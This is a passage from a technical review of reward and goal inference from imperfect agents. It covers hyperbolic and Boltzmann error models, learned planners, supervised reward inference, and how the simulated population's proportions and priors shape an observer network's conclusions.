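The agent walks three squares east, turns and takes orange, which is worth 1 to it. In the simulated population, the value of blue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, so before the walk there is a 75% chance that the agent values blue more. The table shows what the ideal observer should conclude if every simulated agent errs in the same way.

| Error style | The agent takes orange if blue is worth | Chance that it values blue more |
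|---|---|---|
| Overconfident ($n = 2$) | Less than 1.01 | 1% |
| None | Less than 1.11 | 10% |
| Underconfident ($n = 0.5$) | Less than 1.33 | 25% |
| Boltzmann ($\beta = 1$, one choice at the turning) | Anything, but less often as the value rises | 54% |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic ($k = 1$) | Less than 2.22 | 55% |
| Naive hyperbolic ($k = 1$) | Less than 3.33 | 70% |
| Four-step horizon | Anything | 75% |

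The hyperbolic rows come from comparing discounted values. At the turning, orange is one step away and counts for $1/2$. If blue is worth $b$, it counts for $0.9b/6$, so the agent turns aside whenever $b$ is below 3.33. A naive agent with $b = 3$ sets out for blue but turns aside to orange on the way. A sophisticated agent with the same values would foresee this and take the other corridor, so finding a sophisticated agent at the turning is evidence that it didn't want blue very much.

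An observer network trained on overconfident agents would assign a probability close to 1 to this agent preferring orange, while one trained on agents with a four-step horizon would infer nothing about how much the agent values blue. Observing the agent in other mazes, such as one without the ice or one with blue closer, could distinguish some of these explanations.

Some routes suggest a particular kind of error, whatever the agent wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* describes a walker who sets out for a vegetarian café but stops on the way at a doughnut shop, even though another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Her route is poor whether she prefers the café or doughnuts, but a naive hyperbolic planner would take it.

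### Assuming the wrong errors

Chan and colleagues measured how much such mistakes harm reward inference. They simulated agents with known rewards and errors, then computed the exact posterior over rewards, sometimes with the correct planner and sometimes with a wrong one. They used simulation because a researcher can't choose which errors a volunteer makes or check the volunteer's true reward. Researchers would have to estimate that reward from the volunteer's behaviour and reports of what they wanted, and if they misjudged which errors affected these, the reward they tested against would be wrong too.

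Treating systematically mistaken agents as Boltzmann-rational made the inferences much worse, sometimes worse than the prior, so an observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour. In one gridworld, an agent with a short horizon walked to a reward at the bottom of the grid because it couldn't see the one at the top. An observer that assumed Boltzmann noise concluded that the bottom reward couldn't be much smaller than the top one.

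An observer that assumed the right error style but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. The same was true when the observer confused the two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed horizon and a low discount factor. This suggests that, for a designer, including an error style matters more than setting it exactly.

Chan and colleagues also found that errors can make an agent's reward easier to infer. They simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards that put different weights on speed. Guessing uniformly among the four gives a log loss of 1.386. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, they merged in much the same way whatever their reward, and the loss was 1.383. When they planned three steps ahead, those with the most weight on speed overtook by going off the road, and the loss fell to 0.690. Adding errors to the simulator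 may therefore raise a network's label accuracy even if real people don't make those errors.

### Learning the planner instead of writing it

The reason to learn a planner from data is that nobody has a complete list of human errors. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer that assumes hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. Shah and colleagues asked whether an observer could learn how someone plans without assuming a particular bias.

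The researchers used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate value iteration but have adjustable weights, so it can also learn mistaken ways of planning. Given a map and its rewards, the network predicts the agent's moves. It is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the difference between the predicted moves and the agent's. To infer an unknown reward, the researchers then fixed the weights and used gradient descent to adjust a guessed reward until the predicted moves matched the behaviour. This isn't amortized inference, because each case requires a new search. But much of the training data came from simulated agents, and the researchers varied those agents while keeping the inference method the same.

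The agents acted in random 14-by-14 gridworlds with seven squares that gave a reward or a penalty. The twelve kinds of demonstrator were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident agents, and a version of each with Boltzmann noise. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for a gridworld, and the researchers averaged the results over ten random seeds. They scored an inferred reward by computing the optimal plan for it and measuring how much of the attainable true reward that plan collected.

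In two versions, they trained the planner on simulated optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator plans the same way. In a third, they trained it on 7,000 of the demonstrator's own policies with the true rewards, then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In the "joint" versions, they provided no rewards and adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together. For one of these, they first trained the planner on 7,000 additional policies from simulated optimal agents. The last row of the table is for an exact, smoothed version of value iteration, which needs no training.

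| Source of the planner | Reward recovered, optimal demonstrators | Reward recovered, Boltzmann demonstrators | Average over all twelve kinds | Action accuracy, optimal demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated optimal agents | 87.3% | 8.5% | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Simulated Boltzmann agents | 73.9% | 90.7% | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Demonstrators with known rewards | 86.9% | 91.4% | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Joint, started from optimal agents | 88.5% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 63.6% |
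| Joint, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact value iteration | 98.1% | 8.7% | 71.9% | 25.7% |

The first two rows differ only in the simulated agents that trained the planner. Changing those agents cut the reward recovered from Boltzmann demonstrators from 90.7% to 8.5%. The noisy population was the safer default because the recovered reward fell much less when the demonstrators didn't match it. This is probably because a model that assumes perfect planning has to attribute every random step to the agent's goal. The effect of combined errors was hard to predict from the effect of each error alone. A planner trained on optimal agents recovered 86.7% from noisy underconfident demonstrators, but only 7.0% from noisy overconfident ones.

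Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a planner was small compared with the accuracy lost by using a neural network instead of an exact planner. As evidence, they cited results for optimal demonstrators of 98.1% for the exact planner, 86.9% for learning from known rewards and 86.2% for joint learning. Their table gives 88.5% for joint learning and lists 86.2% for a version that alternates between adjusting the planner and the rewards, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

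The choice of demonstrators matters more. On the six kinds without noise, the exact planner averaged 95.8% and the planner learned from known rewards averaged 86.6%. On the six noisy kinds, the exact planner averaged only 48.1%, while the learned planner averaged 92.5%. The learned planner was therefore well ahead overall, and the conclusion holds only for demonstrators whose errors the exact planner could handle.

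### Better predictions and worse rewards

When Shah and colleagues omitted the training on simulated optimal agents, joint learning recovered almost none of the reward but predicted behaviour better. To measure prediction, they moved the walls, kept the rewards in place and tested how often the learned planner and reward together gave the demonstrator's action. Without the optimal start, accuracy on optimal demonstrators was 72.4%, compared with 63.6% with it. The version without the start was also the most accurate of all the methods for each of the other eleven kinds of demonstrator. (No method could come close to 100%, because many squares have several equally good moves.)

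The exact planner had the opposite result. On optimal demonstrators it recovered 98.1% of the reward, but its action accuracy was 25.7%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five actions.

Accuracy and reward recovery can diverge like this because prediction tests the planner and the reward as a pair, while the recovery score tests the inferred reward with a perfect planner. If the learned planner and reward are both the negatives of the true ones, they still predict the agent's walk perfectly, even after the walls move. But a perfect planner given the negated reward moves towards high numbers and so avoids the agent's favourite square. The pair could also fail in less orderly ways, because the reward map has 196 adjustable numbers and the planner can learn to use them as an arbitrary code for directions.

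An observer can therefore predict behaviour accurately without having separated wants from errors correctly, as one would expect from the proof that behaviour fits any reward. In this experiment, the planner resolved this ambiguity by learning from simulated optimal agents that agents go towards high numbers. Shah and colleagues stated the assumption that the demonstrator is "close" to optimal, but it entered the calculation only as 7,000 examples. These examples gave the observer a usable reward but reduced its accuracy by about nine percentage points.

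In the table, the version without the optimal start has exactly the same reward recovery, 2.6% with an error of 3.7, for all twelve kinds of demonstrator. This is strange for such different agents and may be a mistake in the table. The alternating version without the optimal start has different figures for each kind, all below zero because some squares carry penalties, so the finding doesn't depend on the column with identical figures.

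### From behaviour to reward in one pass

An observer network can avoid the separate search by learning to map behaviour directly to rewards. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train one network $f$ to summarise an agent's walks $T_1, \dots, T_N$ and another, $g$, to estimate the reward of any state $S$ from that summary. Training minimises the average squared error,

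$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(g(S, f(T_1,\dots,T_N)) - R(S)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $R(S)$ is the simulator's record of the reward. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, they prove, the estimate approaches the average reward under the posterior. A plan that is best for this average is also the best plan given everything the observer knows. However, the average can hide disagreement. A state that is equally likely to be worth 1 and −1 gets the same estimate, zero, as one that certainly doesn't matter.

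On Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, this approach came close to the maximum for all twelve kinds of demonstrator and always did at least as well as the planner learned from known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues think it succeeded because it skips imitating the demonstrator with an imperfect planner. The finding that learned methods lose too much accuracy is therefore out of date, at least for small gridworlds with about 5,000 labelled examples.

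They also tested the method on simulated robot arms whose behaviour was far from optimal. Some arms circled around the wrong place, and others only reached towards a goal when the task was to pick up an object and put it there. A new robot trained on the rewards the network inferred from these gestures covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Methods that copied the gestures or assumed they were optimal made no progress. Large random errors did more harm than large systematic ones, because the network could learn to reverse a systematic error.

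The method needs training behaviour paired with known rewards, and the behaviour it later interprets must come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and colleagues say that the behaviour itself "need not be known or modeled". This is true of the network, but they wrote the arms' errors themselves in their experiments. For example, some arms reached for the mirror image of the goal. A network trained on those arms would, if it learned perfectly, place a person's goal on the opposite side from where the person was reaching.

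### Biased partners with hidden rewards

A designer can give agents unusual rewards and let them pursue these well, instead of writing errors into the planner. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) did this in Overcooked to train an artificial partner for human players (*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*). The usual method trains a pool of simulated partners that all try to maximise the game's score and then trains an adaptive agent to play with any of them. In a kitchen where the tomatoes were far away, one such pool contained only agents that cooked onion soup. The adaptive agent trained with that pool ruined its partner's tomato soup by adding onions.

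Yu and colleagues gave each biased partner a hidden reward,

$$R_w = \sum_j w_j\, \phi_j,$$

where $\phi_j$ records an event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering soup, and $w_j$ is a randomly chosen weight. They trained many partners, kept those whose behaviour differed most and added others that simply maximised the score, for a pool of 36. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the resulting agent scored 277.9 on average, while agents from three earlier methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The improvement was much smaller with partners modelled on human data in onion-only kitchens. Sixty volunteers also tried the agents, and overall they found this one the most helpful.

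Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed policy is a best response in the game under some hidden reward. The impossibility theorem relies on the same freedom to fit a reward to any policy, but here the planner is fixed and the reward accounts for everything unusual in the behaviour. Someone who likes tomatoes, someone who hasn't noticed the onions and someone who has misread the order would all get the same hidden reward if they acted the same way.

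This does little harm in Yu and colleagues' setting, because the adaptive agent has to anticipate its partner and raise the game's score but doesn't have to report what the partner wants. It becomes a problem if another designer uses the weights as goal labels. One of the scripted test partners keeps putting dishes on the counters. A hidden reward that reproduces this behavior gives the partner points for every dish it puts down, so an assistant that relied on the label would bring more dishes.

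The choice of events also limits what partners can want, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing them requires knowledge of the game. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) allows each partner at most three non-zero preferences, so that it has a few recognisable tendencies instead of an arbitrary mixture. The resulting prior treats simple preferences as common. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), an agent trained with randomly weighted behaviours scored higher with human players than an ordinary self-trained agent in every kitchen but one. The researchers think the exception shows how important it is to choose the right behaviours to reward.

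### How accurate the planner has to be

No designer will describe human planning perfectly, so it matters whether a small error in the assumed planner leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give two answers in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They consider an observer that picks the reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make the data most probable under its assumed planner $\tilde\pi$. The true parameters are $\theta^*$, and the true planner is $\pi^*$.

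If actions vary continuously, then for any assumed planner and any dataset, an almost identical true planner exists that makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half of the largest possible. The proof constructs a demonstrator whose probabilities differ from the assumed ones only at the exact actions in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator contrived and unlikely in practice.

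For the second answer, they assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further won't make the action more likely again. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\bigr),$$

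so improving the planner lowers the limit on the error. The constant $c$ measures how strongly the data favour the best-fitting reward over its neighbours. If behaviour barely depends on the reward, $c$ is small and the bound allows large errors.

The bound can be very loose for short-sightedness. Hong and colleagues show that the divergence on the right is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)},$$

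where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, this limit is 640, which rules out almost nothing. The result is therefore compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors.

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, the inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed planner approached the true one. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game, trained a policy to imitate them and used it as the true planner. The players tended not to account properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of where they wanted to land improved as its assumed planner became more like the trained policy,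 with no sudden failures. But each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the researchers assumed that the data could identify it. Goal inference usually involves more unknowns, which give an error in the planner more ways to distort the result.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. According to Schwarzer and colleagues' summary of a result from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an observer that assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner is guaranteed to find the right policies only if the demonstrator takes optimal actions more often than any others. A person who slips at random usually meets this condition, but the naive agent with $b = 3$ in the corridor doesn't, because it turns aside for orange every time.

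### Errors that vary or fade

Most of these experiments give an agent one error style, or one style plus noise, and keep it constant. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that people show many kinds of error at once, including some that nobody has modelled yet. Recent work tries to derive errors from a cause instead of listing them. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes apparently irrational behaviour to imperfect memory. As an agent acts, the observer updates many guesses about how the agent's memory works and, for each one, many guesses about what the agent currently remembers. The researchers accept that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) looks for biases in what people pay attention to when they plan, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*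 (2026) lets the planning horizon depend on the situation. A designer could put any of these mechanisms into a simulator.

People also make fewer mistakes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling human errors assume a fixed policy. It tries to infer rewards from an agent that is still improving. Someone new to a building might walk past the café every day for a week before discovering it, then go there daily. If the simulated agents never learn, an observer network has to attribute this change to something else in its population, such as a new taste for coffee or a belief that the café has just opened.

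## Setting the proportions of each kind of agent and changing them later

A designer who has written several kinds of agent still has to decide how many of each to simulate. In one ToMnet population, for example, a fifth of the agents received a high penalty for each move, though the task did not require that proportion. A simpler population makes it possible to calculate the effect of such a choice.

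### One walk to the nearest object

Every maze contains a green, a blue, a pink and an orange object. A share $r$ of the agents always takes the nearest object. The rest always take their favourite, however far away. Within each type, each colour is the favourite of a quarter of the agents. The observer sees an agent take the green object, which is the nearest, and has to estimate the probability that green is the agent's favourite.

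The agents whose favourite is green all take it here, whichever type they are. Among the other three-quarters, only the share $r$ does. Bayes' rule therefore gives

$$P(\text{green is the favourite}) = \frac{1/4}{1/4 + 3r/4} = \frac{1}{1+3r}.$$

| Share $r$ of nearest-object agents | Green is its favourite | It always takes the nearest object | It will take green when something else is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
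| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 17% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 80% | 20% |

Even a small share of nearest-object agents has a large effect, because all of them take green in this maze but only a quarter of the other agents do. Seeing an agent walk to green therefore multiplies the odds that it is a nearest-object agent by four.

The example assumes that no two objects are equally close, that agents never make mistakes, and that favourites never change. Its agents are also more extreme than real ones usually are, since most people would walk a little further for something they like. The simulator records the nearest-object agents' favourites as their goals, even though these favourites never affect what the agents do.

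### How long the proportions matter

Suppose the observer watches the same agent in a second maze, where green is again the nearest object and the agent takes it. Both types would have done this, so with $r = 0.2$ the probability stays at 62.5%.

If the agent instead passes a nearer object to reach green, it can't be a nearest-object agent, so green must be its favourite, whether the designer chose 5% or 50%. If it takes a blue object that is the nearest, it must be a nearest-object agent, because an agent that always takes its favourite would have returned to green. The proportions don't matter in this case either, but the probability that each colour is the favourite returns to 25%, so the observer knows less about the favourite than before.

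How soon one of these revealing walks occurs depends on the mazes. If the simulator places the objects at random, green is nearest in a quarter of new mazes. The chance that the agent's type is still unclear is 25% after one more maze and 1.6% after three. People's surroundings change much less. In an office where the green snack is nearest on nine days out of ten, there is a 35% chance that a person's type will still be unclear after ten more days. If the layout never changes, the designer's choice of $r$ still determines the answer after a thousand walks.

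The effect of $r$ also depends on the test maze. When green is nearest, networks trained with $r = 0.05$ and $r = 0.5$ both predict that the agent will take green. When something else is nearest, one network gives green a probability of 83% and the other gives it 20%. A test set with few such mazes would hardly distinguish the two networks.

Training mazes need the same variety. If the green object is nearest in every maze, no simulated agent ever passes a nearer object to reach it. An observer network trained on these mazes has no examples from which to learn what such a detour means.

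Some researchers change the environment to make goals easier to infer, an approach called goal recognition design. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) measure the difficulty by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take before it reveals its goal. If the best routes to two goals diverge at the first step, the number is zero. Calculating it requires working out the agent's behaviour for each goal in every layout considered. Kasumba and colleagues therefore trained a network on simulated examples to estimate it, then used the network to choose changes, such as blocking a square or moving an ingredient in an Overcooked kitchen. They also tested the method with people and report that the altered environments made the participants' goals easier to recognise.

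The measure depends on how the agent behaves. Kasumba and colleagues calculate it for optimal agents, hyperbolic agents and models trained on human data. No layout reveals the favourite of an agent that always takes the nearest object, because it walks the same path whatever its favourite is. A designer could still use the method to find mazes that reveal the other agents' favourites, but would also need mazes that distinguish those agents from the ones that take the nearest object.

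### A kind of agent with no share

At $r = 0$, the simulated population includes no agent that takes green when green is nearest and blue when blue is nearest. The posterior given by Bayes' rule is therefore undefined for such an agent.

Adding random slips lets the observer make a prediction, but a poor one. Suppose all the simulated agents go for their favourite object 97% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other three at random. A real agent takes green, blue, pink and orange in four successive mazes, each time because that object is nearest. The ideal network assigns each colour an equal chance of being the favourite, so for the fifth maze it gives each object a probability of 25%, wherever the objects are. Observing more walks doesn't help, because none of the simulated agents chooses by distance.

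One nearest-object agent in a thousand would be enough to prevent this. After the same four walks, the ideal network would give a 99.9% probability that the agent was a nearest-object agent. For agents of the other type, the estimate after a single walk to a nearby green object would fall only from 100% to 99.7%, if there are no slips. One in a thousand is enough only if the trained network is accurate about such a rare kind of agent.

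### Goals and error styles that go together

So far, an agent's favourite has been independent of its type. This independence is easy to program, but like $r$, it is an assumption about people. Someone in a hurry may want different things from someone with a free afternoon, and may also be more inclined to take whatever is closest.

Let $r_c$ be the share of nearest-object agents among those whose favourite is colour $c$. After a walk to a green object that is nearest,

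$$P(\text{green is the favourite}) = \frac{1}{1 + r_{\text{blue}} + r_{\text{pink}} + r_{\text{orange}}}.$$

The share of nearest-object agents among those that prefer green does not affect the result, because agents that prefer green take it either way. Suppose that half of the agents that prefer green always take the nearest object, and a tenth of the others do. Nearest-object agents still make up 20% of the population, but the probability that an agent seen taking green prefers it is now 77% instead of 62.5%. The overall share is therefore not enough to calculate this probability.

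The difference grows if the agent next takes a blue object because it is nearest, which reveals that it is a nearest-object agent. Under independence, the probability that green is its favourite falls to 25%. In the correlated population it falls only to 62.5%, the share of nearest-object agents that prefer green. Further observation doesn't change that estimate because these agents' actions, like those of the blind agents in ToMnet's maze, don't depend on their favourites.

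Correlations can also make a goal identifiable earlier. In *GRAIL* (2026), simulated agents take shortest routes to one of two goals but habitually favour some of these routes. Parts of the routes suit both goals equally well, so a method that treats all shortest routes as equally likely can't distinguish the goals from those parts. GRAIL learns the agents' usual routes from ten examples for each goal. In this test, all three versions of it identified the goals perfectly from the first 20% to 40% of a route.

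Inferring goals from a habit of the simulated agents works only if the people being observed share that habit. Suppose 90% of the simulated agents heading for the first goal start by going east, and only 10% of those heading for the second do. If the two goals are equally common, one step east raises the inferred probability of the first goal from 50% to 90%. For a person without this habit, the correct probability would still be 50%.

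### Broad mixtures and what they cost

Nobody knows the right value of $r$ for people, so a cautious designer might include many kinds of agent and give each a reasonable share. The argument for this is strongest when the alternative is to leave a kind out. If 5% of real agents are nearest-object agents and the simulator has none, the network assigns probability 1 to the wrong favourite in 13% of the cases where an agent takes a nearby green object, and its log loss on that 13% is infinite.

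The argument is weaker for shares above zero. When the true share is 0.05, a network trained at 0.5 loses an average of 0.48 nats in its estimate of the favourite after such a walk, compared with 0.61 nats for a network trained at 0.05 when the true share is 0.5. Overestimating the share of agents that merely take what is nearest therefore does slightly less harm here than underestimating it.

Adding more kinds of agents means that more habits can explain each walk. Suppose the designer adds agents that always take the leftmost object and agents that always take the first one they see. If each of the three habits has a share of 10%, and the agent takes a green object that is nearest, leftmost and first seen, the probability that green is its favourite is 53%. With only the 10% of nearest-object agents, it would be 77%. The observer also has to wait longer for certainty, because the agent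 must choose green when it is not nearest, when it is not leftmost and when the agent did not see it first. A single maze may be enough if green meets all three conditions there.

If the network is only ever given one agent, its answer depends only on the average value of $r$ in the simulator. Drawing $r$ uniformly from 0 to 1 therefore gives the same 40% as fixing it at 0.5.

The range becomes useful when the network is shown several agents from the same place. In a hierarchical mixture, the simulator can first draw a value of $r$ for a town, then draw many agents from that town and show them to the network together. If the types of ten other people in the town are already known, and one of them is a nearest-object agent, the expected value of $r$ falls from 0.5 to 0.17. After the eleventh person takes one walk to a nearby green object, the probability that green is their favourite is then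 67% instead of 40%. ToMnet could not learn about a town in this way, because each of its training examples showed a single agent.

Statisticians call learning a shared prior from many individuals empirical Bayes. The transformers in *Universal priors* solve problems of this kind, and they came very close to the exact hierarchical answer. The researchers chose mixtures on which the exact method itself made sizeable errors, so that they could compare the transformer's deviation with those errors. None of these mixtures involved agents with goals.

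Watching a whole town also has limits, especially if its layout is fixed. Suppose green is always nearest and 40% of the inhabitants take it. This would happen if all four colours were equally popular and 20% of people took whatever was nearest, or if everybody took their favourite and 40% preferred green. The first explanation gives a probability of 62.5% that someone who takes green prefers it, and the second gives 100%. Observing more inhabitants doesn't help to choose between them, so the answer still depends on the designer's assumptions, which are now about how $r$ and the popularity of green are likely to vary between towns.

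### Reweighting a trained network's answers

The proportions of agents may also differ between a network's training and its later use. In inverse planning, as in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, the prior over goals is a separate term that a user can replace. A trained observer network has no such term, but a user who knows the training proportions can sometimes correct its output.

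Yang, Rissanen and colleagues (2025), in *PriorGuide*, give a short proof of the rule. In the notation of goal inference, if the prior over goals changes from $p(g)$ to $p'(g)$, then

$$p'(g \mid \tau) \propto \frac{p'(g)}{p(g)}\, p(g \mid \tau).$$

The user multiplies each probability by the new prior over the old one and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the network trained with $r = 0.2$ is used on a new population in which only 10% of agents prefer green and 30% prefer each of the other colours. When an agent walks to a nearby green object, the network still assigns green a probability of 62.5% and each other colour 12.5%. Multiplying green's probability by $0.1/0.25$ and the others by $0.3/0.25$, then rescaling them to sum to 100%, lowers green to 35.7%. A network trained from the start on the new population would ideally give the same answer.

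The rule is exact only if agents with a given goal behave as they did before, so that $p(\tau \mid g)$ is unchanged. Changing $r$, the share of nearest-object agents, breaks this condition. If $r$ falls from 0.2 to 0.05 while all four colours remain equally popular, the ratio of new to old prior is 1 for every goal. Reweighting therefore leaves the probability of green at 62.5%, but the correct value is 87%.

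To correct for this, the user needs the probability of every combination of goal and type. The simulator can supply both labels, and the network can learn to output all eight probabilities. The table shows the calculation.

| Explanation of the walk to green | Probability at $r = 0.2$ | Multiply by | Probability at $r = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers green, takes its favourite | 50% | 0.95/0.8 | 82.6% |
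| Prefers green, takes the nearest | 12.5% | 0.05/0.2 | 4.3% |
| Prefers another colour, takes the nearest (all three colours) | 37.5% | 0.05/0.2 | 13.0% |

The first two rows of the last column add up to 87%. Separate estimates of goal and type, such as "62.5% green" and "50% nearest-object agent", would not be enough because they leave out how the two are related. A user who treated them as independent would again get 62.5%.

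A kind of agent with no share in the training population can't be added this way, because the user would have to divide by zero. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) makes a similar point about its network, which is trained to draw conclusions from two datasets that may not match. The network is valid only over the support of its simulator, so the paper treats the simulator's coverage as part of the method.

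Very small shares are risky too, because reweighting magnifies the network's errors. Suppose a network trained at $r = 0.01$ is used where $r = 0.5$. After a walk to a nearby green object, it should give a probability of 3.9% that the agent always takes the nearest object, which reweighting corrects to 80%. If the network outputs 2% instead, the corrected figure is 67%. It would be safer to train with a substantial share of every kind of agent and lower shares afterwards by reweighting.

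### Networks that take the prior as an input

Another solution is to give the network the proportions as an input. For each training example, the simulator draws a new value of $r$, then draws an agent, and gives the network both $r$ and the agent's behaviour. After training, the user can enter any value of $r$ within the range used in training. This would make $r$ as open to dispute as $\beta$ is in inverse planning.

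The designer still has to decide how often each value of $r$ appears in training, but this choice matters much less. It determines which values of $r$ a real network is trained on enough to be accurate, but it would not change an ideal network's answer for any given $r$. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) draws this distinction for networks that infer one part of a larger statistical model and take the relevant values from the rest as inputs. A network for individual agents could work the same way, with a separate calculation estimating $r$ for the whole town.

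General methods of this sort already exist. *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (Chang, Loka and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Amortized Conditioning Engine (ACE), which accepts a separate prior for each unknown quantity, in the form of a histogram. During training, the simulator draws a prior at random and then draws the true value from it, so the network learns how much weight to give the prior a user enters. The designer must decide in advance which quantities matter, much as when choosing goal labels.

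Because the priors are separate, a user of ACE could enter how common each favourite is and how common each type is, but could not specify that half of the agents who prefer green always take the nearest object. In principle, a designer could remove this limit by treating favourite and type as a single variable with eight possible values, but with more traits the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

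*Distribution Transformers* (2025) presents a network that converts a prior directly into a posterior. Yang and colleagues describe both as mixtures of bell curves. Like ACE, the network must be trained on a suitable range of priors. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) presents a network that also takes the likelihood as an input. In goal inference the likelihood comes from the planner, so such a network might one day let a user change how agents err without retraining. At present it works with particular families of likelihood, and adding a new family requires a small extra network. The likelihood for an agent planning its way through a maze would be much harder to handle than a standard statistical formula.

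PriorGuide, the method of Yang and colleagues, can apply a new prior without being trained on a range of priors. It uses a diffusion model, a network that produces samples from the posterior by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, PriorGuide shifts the sample towards values that are more probable under the new prior than under the old. The new prior can include correlations between traits. With four favourites and two types, the user can reweight the eight probabilities by hand, so PriorGuide would be unnecessary. It could be useful for continuous traits such as a discount factor or the strength of a preference.

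The correction is approximate, and its extra steps take time. Yang and colleagues recommend PriorGuide for problems with about four to twenty unknown quantities, and only if the new prior overlaps substantially with the old one. They tested it on six problems by training a classifier to distinguish its samples from correct ones. A score of 50% means the classifier is only guessing, and higher scores mean worse samples. PriorGuide scored between 51% and 64% on five of the problems. With strongly informative new priors, the original network without the correction scored at least 95% on four of the six.

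The sixth problem, a model of how people combine signals from different senses, is the closest to inferring something about a person, and PriorGuide did worst on it. With a mildly informative new prior, it scored 88%, slightly worse than the uncorrected network's 86%, although its estimates of the unknown quantities were closer to the truth. With strongly informative priors, it scored 72%, better than the uncorrected network's 98%.

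Nobody appears to have applied ACE, Distribution Transformers, PriorGuide or the newer 2026 methods to goal inference yet. The obstacles seem practical. A simulator that records each agent's goal and error style provides the labels these methods need, but someone would still have to define the traits, cover a wide range of proportions and check the answers on agents that plan.

### Keeping the prior outside the network

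*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by giving the network a different task. The goal is to infer what people try to avoid, what they expect, and how precisely they perceive and move. The network takes a set of these traits and a sensory signal and returns the best action for a person with those traits, without observing anyone. An ordinary Bayesian calculation then infers a real person's traits by using the network to predict actions for many sets of traits and comparing the predictions with the person's observed actions.

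The prior over traits is part of that calculation, so a researcher can change it, including its correlations, without retraining. The range of traits used in training still limits where the network is accurate. Training took ten minutes, and sampling then took about ten seconds per person for sixty trials. This is slower than a single pass through an observer network, but fast enough for most experiments. Straub and colleagues applied the method to data from three experiments on human movement, and to cases where either a person's expectations or their costs can explain the same behaviour.

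Their tasks involve one continuous response at a time, such as reproducing a distance, which is much simpler than planning a route. Rationality is also built into the network, because it returns the best action given the person's costs and beliefs. To allow for short-sightedness or overconfidence, a researcher would have to add it to the simulated actor and retrain the network.

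## Using trained agents, fitted human models or language models as the population

A designer can use agents whose error styles nobody wrote by hand. Agents trained by trial and error develop their own habits, models fitted to human data copy mistakes that people make, and a language model can play a user from a short description. Preference researchers also use much simpler simulated users that only apply a rule for choosing between options. With each source, the designer still has some choices to make, including what to record as the goal.

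| Source of agents | What the designer stops choosing | What the designer still chooses | Where the goal label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained by trial and error | Particular mistakes and habits | Rewards, memory, field of view, training mazes | The training reward |
| Models fitted to human data | How often people err, and how badly | The task, the volunteers, the form of the model | The task, a questionnaire or the model's own reward term |
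| Users with a choice rule | Almost nothing | Possible preferences, their proportions, the rule | The preferences the designer gave each user |
| Language-model personas | The formula for choosing | Prompts, questions, which personas to keep | The persona's description |

### Agents that learned to act

In ToMnet's later experiments, Rabinowitz and colleagues used trained agents that had to reach a subgoal and then their favourite object. Blind agents could not see the maze but could remember their past moves and rewards. A second kind saw a 5-by-5 window but had no memory, and a third had both a window and a memory. The training set had 120 agents, one for each combination of three kinds, four favourite objects and ten random seeds (different starting points for training). The test set had another 120 agents, from ten further seeds.

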